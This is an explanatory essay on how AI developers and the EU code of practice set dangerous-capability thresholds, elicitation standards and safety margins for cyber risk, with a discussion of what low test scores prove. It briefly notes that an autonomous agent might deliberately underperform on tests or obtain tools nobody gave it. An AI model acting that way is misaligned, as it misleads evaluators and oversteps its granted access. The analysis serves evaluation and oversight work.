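OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly define their thresholds as outcomes. They use question scores as only part of the evidence when deciding whether a model is safe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned here with harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

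At an earlier stage, OpenAI's automated tests use "indicative thresholds", scores that it chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. The results go to a group of OpenAI leaders, who judge them along with other evidence and can ask for deeper study by experts. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. Under OpenAI's rules on elicitation, though, those scores should come from a strong test of the agent as well as of what the model knows.

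Developers can voluntarily sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Each developer that signs sets its own thresholds by defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

| Rules | What defines the line | How scores count | Elicitation | Allowance for error |
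|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outcomes, such as automated attacks on protected targets | Indicative thresholds, then judgement | Strongest settings, best available scaffolds, few refusals | Treats one round of tests as a lower bound; sets no fixed margin |
| Meta, for Code World Model | Outcomes, such as compromising a well-defended company network | Comparison with three open models | Recommended settings, best of several prompts, ten attempts, two basic tools | Gives confidence intervals and lists the tests' limits |
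| EU code | Measurable capability tiers that the developer chooses | Evidence for placing a model in a tier; light benchmarks can reduce further testing | Matches likely attackers and the expected scaffolds and tools | Requires a safety margin; leaves its size to the developer |

The EU code has the most extensive requirements for margins. Developers must allow for improvements after the test, under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and the chance that someone bypasses the safeguards. The code gives no formula for combining these, so two developers could choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

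The code applies to model developers, not to everyone who builds an agent from a model. But under the code, the assessment should still cover the software and computing power that others can foreseeably add. For most risks, the code suggests giving testers at least 20 working days and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

The AI Act sets one fixed threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold determines which developers have extra duties, not which models are safe. The code's drafters warned that a threshold that once covered a handful of models might cover hundreds within a few years. A fixed threshold for quiz scores would probably also cover many more models over time.

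Anthropic publishes long reports in which it argues for a risk rating. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models pose little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. The relevant threshold is again an outcome, progress at twice its rate before AI assistance.

In August, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, and describes the rating as less confident than before. The threshold concerns research rather than hacking, but any developer that argues from low scores needs harder tests or a different argument once models pass the existing ones.

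### Meta's comparison with other models

A developer that compares a new model with its peers, as Meta did, doesn't have to say what score is dangerous. The comparison also cancels out some errors, because a poor scaffold or short time limit affects all the models being compared, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Code World Model didn't come first among the four models on any of the four cyber tests, but this is only modest evidence that it is no more dangerous than the others. If all four models were equally good and luck decided the order, a given model would miss first place on four independent tests about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴). A model with a 50 per cent chance of coming first on each test would miss first place on all four about 6 per cent of the time. The results are therefore evidence against Code World Model being much better at hacking than the other three, at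 least with the tools Meta gave it.

Meta's test results are weaker evidence of what the model could do after further training. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that the attacker is not an expert in developing language models, though it plans to include such tests in future. But anyone can download this model, and one expert could fine-tune it and share the result with other attackers. OpenAI's framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what to test when a developer will release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Under the EU code, testers should match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the risk scenario, so whether they should test fine-tuning depends on who those attackers are.

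Comparing new models with their peers can also let the accepted level of risk creep up. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than the last, testers dismiss the difference as noise, and the model joins the comparison group. After ten releases, the baseline has risen by 20 points. The EU code limits this by restricting which models can serve as a "safe reference". A reference model must have been on the market before the code came out or have completed a full risk assessment. The developer making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model to judge its risks, and it won't always know enough about a rival's downloadable model.

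OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument about marginal risk only in narrow circumstances. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after judging that this wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this decision on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments.

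OpenAI acted before it had determined whether Astra met the threshold. It tightened access to networks and tools, monitored the model's written reasoning for risky actions, and paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

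Developers usually apply safeguards only after showing that a model is over the threshold, so uncertain results lead to fewer precautions. OpenAI instead treated uncertain results as a reason to take more precautions. Under the usual approach, Astra would have gone another 25 days without the new controls.

OpenAI's later finding justified the caution in this case, but we can't tell from one case how often the same rule would raise a false alarm. The announcement gives no scores or cut-off, so outsiders can't check whether another model with the same results would get the same treatment.

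OpenAI describes Astra's dangerous abilities as what it can do "with the right tools and access", which is a claim about agent systems. A score on a set of questions could be evidence for that claim, but it would not be equivalent to it.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

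### What a low score proves

Screening with a single-prompt test is appealing because it can rule out danger with little effort. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers' arguments for safety at the time relied mainly on the claim that current models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried. A low score looks like direct evidence for that claim.

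Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish only lower bounds on a model's capabilities. A model that completes an attack without copying the solution can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right way to use the model. In one test they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. GPT-4 Turbo is old, and newer models may need less help, but its score would have been below any threshold between 5 and 71 per cent in the first test and above it with the new scaffold.

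They add that a model may be able to learn a missing skill from its prompt. A model that narrowly fails at each part of an attack could therefore succeed after reading the right instructions.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. The testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model, so they don't have to find everything it could do. That is possible if the testers have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it, and if attackers can't steal the weights. It is much harder when the developer publishes the weights, since attackers then have the same access. The exception doesn't cover an agent that acts on its own, because the agent might use abilities that its testers never found, or deliberately do badly on the test.

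Some upper bounds don't depend on test scores. For example, anyone who knows how OpenAI built GPT-2 can tell that it cannot process audio. Such arguments are weaker for agents, because a capable agent may be able to obtain tools that nobody gave it.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing a test is not strong evidence of inability. That seems right for a single weak test, but a failure can still lower the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose 10 per cent of models are dangerous, and a test wrongly clears 20 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the safe ones. A model the test clears then has a 2.7 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is still above the 1 per cent limit that applies when clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as flagging a safe one.

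Low scores are most convincing as evidence of low risk when a model is far behind. A small model that does badly on all single-prompt tests, and resembles dozens of others that failed as agents, probably doesn't need a month of expert attention. Ruling out such models by their scores is useful to anyone who has to sort through thousands of modified copies of open models. It helps a leading developer much less, because the developer releases only a few important models a year and can test all of them as agents. Those are also the models for which single-prompt tests are least informative.

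### What a screening rule needs

Under a screening rule in the EU code, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if its scores on lightweight benchmarks are no higher than those of a safe reference model, apart from negligible differences. The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and the specific risk. There must also be no new risk scenario and no known difference, such as better tools or weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside testers. Because the rule combines benchmark scores with these other conditions, it is much easier to defend than a cutoff based on scores alone.

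Screening with a light benchmark still depends on a link between benchmark scores and agent results. To test that link, the developer would need models with both scores, including some near the threshold, and agent results from more than one scaffold. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the benchmark misses fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous agents, the developer would have to test it on at least 59 of them without a miss (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). These would have to be reasonably independent models, not 59 versions of the same one. Since so few models have reached the highest levels, the developer would have to validate the benchmark against a lower threshold, such as completing an undefended range, and screen at that threshold.

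The margin has to allow for better scaffolds as well as chance. In the earlier example with 40 tasks, a system at the 50 per cent threshold solves 14 or fewer only 4 per cent of the time, so 14 is a reasonable cut-off if the test captures everything the system can do. But if attackers could add 15 percentage points with a better scaffold, which is about the average gain in the GAIA experiment, a system that would reach 50 per cent with their scaffold has a true rate of only 35 per cent in the test. To keep the chance of clearing that system below 5 per cent, the developer should clear only systems that solve eight or fewer of the 40 tasks, which is a cut-off of 20 per cent.

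Better elicitation allows a smaller margin, and it is probably less of a burden than the false alarms that a very low cut-off would cause. The agent tests behind the rule should therefore remove refusals, raise the budget until scores stop rising, and use the scaffold that suits each model best. Outsiders may still get better results. Slater, the co-founder of Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. This is a vendor's claim, but real attackers could also give a model extra training and add their own expertise.

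A result also needs an expiry date. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) pointed out that a model might later use newer models as tools, which no test at release could include. The EU code requires developers to update their reports if additional tools, more inference compute or materially different integrations seriously undermine the case for a model's safety. A developer that makes such a change itself must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI reopens its assessment after significant changes in how it deploys a model.

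The relationship between quiz scores and agent risk also needs rechecking, since a new scaffold can make agents more dangerous without changing any quiz score. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can respond to a bad result on a later test by tightening safeguards or withdrawing the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only warn them, so the original margin has to allow for every scaffold that anyone might build afterwards.
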